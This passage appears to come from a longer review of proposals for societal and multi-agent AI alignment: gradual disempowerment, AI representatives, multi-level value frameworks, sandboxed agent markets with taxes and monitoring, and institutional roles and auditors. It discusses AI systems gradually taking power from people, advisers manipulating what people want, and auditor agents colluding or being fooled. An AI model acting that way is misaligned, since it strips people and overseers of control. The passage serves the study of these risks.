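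Kulveit replied that people could keep formal power but lose real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the monarch, who once had a large say in how to spend it, now has almost none. People could likewise receive income on paper from an economy they don't control. Their property would also depend on the state's willingness to protect it, and if the state stopped, they would have no wages to fall back on. Culture largely shapes what people want, so consumers can't be an independent check on it.

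A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war, and James II fled the country. If AI systems had to gain power that way, the process would look more like an ordinary takeover. The objection weakens the comparison with kings, but it doesn't show that owners would keep control of an economy they no longer understood.

Much of the disagreement comes from what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks the danger remains even if AI does what its developers want and resolves conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. Davidson would worry much less about such a world. For a government's AI, it also matters whom the AI serves. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee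 their loss of control and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

Good advice might not be enough either. Scientists have warned about climate change in great detail, and governments have still done too little. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power before their AI takes over. Advice can also be a form of control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser who gets people to do what they otherwise would not, or who narrows their options. The model leaves out an adviser who changes what people want, which is the hardest kind of influence to notice because the people affected have no complaint.

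Another suggestion is to give everyone an AI representative that bargains on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommended this, but in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that it isn't sufficient, because firms and states will have representatives too. In Kulveit's example, people hold 60% of the world's power to act, and companies and states hold 20% each. If AI doubles people's power but makes companies and states six times as powerful, people's share falls to a third.

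A person who takes on a large company today faces other people and can sometimes outsmart them. A cheap personal AI would face the most expensive system the company could buy. A company's AI systems can also share information and plans more easily than millions of personal ones with different aims. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, agents with separate users often wasted a shared resource, which suggests that coordination between personal AIs is a real difficulty. The Prague group tried to study bargaining between AI systems of unequal strength, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state that works to keep its citizens powerful. One reader proposed a version of this in which the government gives each citizen an equally capable AI and the AIs debate in a vast parliament.

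Davidson's objections are persuasive against the claim that everyone would lose power, but much less so against the claim that most people would. The villagers would hardly be better off if the two firms' owners stayed in charge. Davidson also worked out a version in which even the owners lose power. In it, around twenty companies sell AI that doesn't seek power but doesn't quite serve its users either. Careless users get ahead of careful ones, and people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control.

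Davidson adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a great improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. This is a fair warning against treating every transfer of control as a loss. But people may find it hard to take control back if the AI turns out to be less well aligned than they thought.

### Finding where the levels disagree

*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) divides society into four levels: individuals and families, organisations, nations, and the world. Each level has its own values, and higher and lower levels influence each other. The framework is a way to find out which levels are in conflict. Hou and Green don't propose a new kind of AI or institution.

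Hou and Green's main case is AI that moderates social media. Companies want people to stay on their sites, so they promote posts that provoke strong reactions, which can divide users and harm whole countries. US law requires companies to remove little beyond criminal material and copyright violations. A company can therefore obey every law and still do serious damage, including abroad. Hou and Green think the attacks on minorities in Myanmar show this. Lower levels can also influence higher ones. Users can put pressure on companies, and the European Union's data protection law has changed practice around the world.

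In the case of the shared supply, the framework would trace the overdrawing from the owners' demand for profit to the firms' agents, then to the villagers and to a national law that allows it. This would help a regulator who had blamed the agents. But the diagnosis wouldn't change the payoffs, so the firms would keep overdrawing until somebody acted on it. Hou and Green have not built or tested anything, and they acknowledge that worldwide rules for online content are "simply not feasible in our pluralistic world".

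### Passing values between levels without distorting them

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time. They think a major cause of failure is that each level passes on a crude measure of what people care about. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the platform counts daily users and investors judge it by quarterly revenue.

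They blame this partly on how designers represent values. A ranking of preferences records that someone chose to keep scrolling, but not whether the reason was friendship or addiction. Written principles such as "be helpful" give reasons but leave too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI could take "helpful" to mean giving the answers or refusing to. Edelman and colleagues want *thick models of value*, which set out what counts as a value, why people hold it and how it relates to other values. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say.

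The best-tested example is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Klingefjord and colleagues. In an interview with a language model, participants consider a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion, and describe what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. On reflection, people who had preferred a reply like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" paid attention to things like whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one such value to another has become wiser. These judgements form a graph, from which an algorithm picks the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

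The test shows that people can accept the method for guiding a chatbot, but nobody in it had money or water at stake, and no institution had to follow the result. Edelman and colleagues describe the wider approach as "still mostly theoretical", and their ideas for markets and governments are proposals.

One proposal is an AI intermediary that represents many consumers and pays companies for real benefits to them instead of for their attention. An intermediary for the villagers could first find out whether they wanted compensation or wanted the village to survive, which a price alone wouldn't reveal. If it then paid each firm not to overdraw, it would have to pay more than 1 per season, because a firm gains 1 by overdrawing. The villagers would have to pay over 2 a season in total to keep water they already had. Edelman and colleagues also mention higher taxes on economic activity that harms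 people, which would put the cost on the firms.

### Designing the market in which agents meet

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a network of AI agents that together have general intelligence, although no single agent does. Individual models have become much more general since then, but the framework is also intended for networks of general systems. The paper proposes four layers of protection, each of which would cover some of the others' failures: a carefully designed market, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation.

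The market would be a sandbox, with controls on everything passing between it and the outside world. Every agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if something went wrong. An agent that harmed others would pay a tax equal to the harm. For example, one that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a higher fee than one that added something new. Agents would also leave a deposit before risky tasks and lose it if they behaved badly.

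Of the four proposals, this one has the most direct effect on the two firms. A firm that overdraws costs its neighbour 2, so a tax equal to that harm would make both firms restrain, just as the regulator's fine did. A tax can also deter the firms from using the deeper well, which contracts between them can't do. The deeper well earns each firm 2.5 but costs the villagers 3. If the firms split a tax of 3, each keeps 1, which is less than the 2 it would earn from restraint. However, this works only if whoever sets the tax counts the harm to the villagers.

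The deposit also has to be larger when overdrawing is less likely to be detected. If inspectors catch it only one time in ten, the deposit has to be above 10 to deter it. That is five seasons' profit under mutual restraint, which a small firm might not have.

Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of the framework and say that many of its measures are not yet fully developed. They also identify two serious difficulties. The first is that a sandbox is safest when its agents can't affect the real world, but firms want pumping agents to affect it. The second is that whoever controls the taxes and the shutdown switches becomes a target for capture. A region that depended on taxes from the two firms would be a poor judge of how much to charge them, so gradual disempowerment could weaken this remedy too. Time may also be short, since *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that, unless people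 change course, an economy of agents will emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human one.

### Giving agents roles and auditors

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, compare today's main training method, in which people correct a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child. They think the method can't work for billions of agents. Their alternative, *institutional alignment*, relies on roles and rules, as a courtroom does. A trial works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles.

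They also want AI systems with different loyalties to check each other. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring system for discrimination, while a court's AI reviews the government's own systems. They cite Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) for the general idea. It studies how people who share resources such as pastures and groundwater make and enforce their own rules.

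For the two firms, this could mean one agent that reads the meters, another that audits the readings, and a third that settles disputes, none of them working for either firm. The villagers could have an agent with the right to complain. But separate roles help only if the agents in them fail in different ways. If the auditor is a copy of the model that runs the pumps, the same trick might fool both, or the two might collude. Evans and colleagues write that an agent's identity matters less than whether it can fill its role. Tomašev and colleagues want to know who each agent is and who owns it. The second view seems safer for auditors.

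Evans and colleagues report no test of institutional alignment. Their experiments show that single models reason better when they simulate a debate among several points of view. Srinivasan and colleagues tested something closer to what Evans and colleagues propose, and found that giving one agent a defined responsibility as safety lead often made the whole team safer. However, that agent worked for the same principal as the rest of the team and did not have to stand up to a powerful firm.

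### When the levels want different things

All four proposals have to deal with real conflicts of interest. Suppose the deeper well also makes vegetables cheaper, so shoppers across the country gain 3, but farmers over the border lose 2 because they use the same water. Mutual restraint earns the firms 4 in total and leaves everyone else as they were.

| Whose gains and losses count | Total with the deeper well | Total with restraint | Better choice |
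|---|---|---|---|
| The two firms | 5 | 4 | Deeper well |
| Firms and villagers | 2 | 4 | Restraint |
| Firms, villagers and the country's shoppers | 5 | 4 | Deeper well |
| All of these and the farmers abroad | 3 | 4 | Restraint |

The answer changes each time the boundary moves outwards. Even counting everybody, which seems fair, requires deciding how to weigh a dry well against cheaper lettuce, and there is no neutral way to do that. If the villagers' losses count double because they are poor, for example, restraint is also the better choice in the third row.

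Hou and Green want the levels to agree with each other and to support human flourishing worldwide. This in effect puts the global level first, but they don't say who would represent it. They explain that stopping at the national level is dangerous because tools that align people with their government would strengthen oppressive governments.

Edelman and colleagues would look for a broader value that explains when each side's concern should come first. This can work when people have misunderstood each other, but it may fail if villagers and shoppers understand each other perfectly and still disagree. The method is also less neutral than it sounds, because somebody has to decide what counts as a value. Moral Graph Elicitation filters out slogans, but a believer might say that following the Bible is a value, not a slogan for something deeper.

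Under the market design of Tomašev and colleagues, the tax rates decide whether the well goes ahead. Charging the firms only for the villagers' losses would stop it, while also crediting them with the shoppers' gains would allow it. Setting the rates therefore means choosing how much weight to give each group, but few people are likely to question that choice when it is hidden in a price. The framework includes several independent overseers, but they could more easily check whether the market follows its rules than whether the rules are fair.

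Evans and colleagues would divide power between institutions so that none could decide alone. Whether this protects the villagers would depend on the voting rule. If a majority of those affected decides, the shoppers win because there are more of them. If every group has a veto, the villagers can stop the firms from drilling, but the firms can also block any new limit on the pumping they already do.
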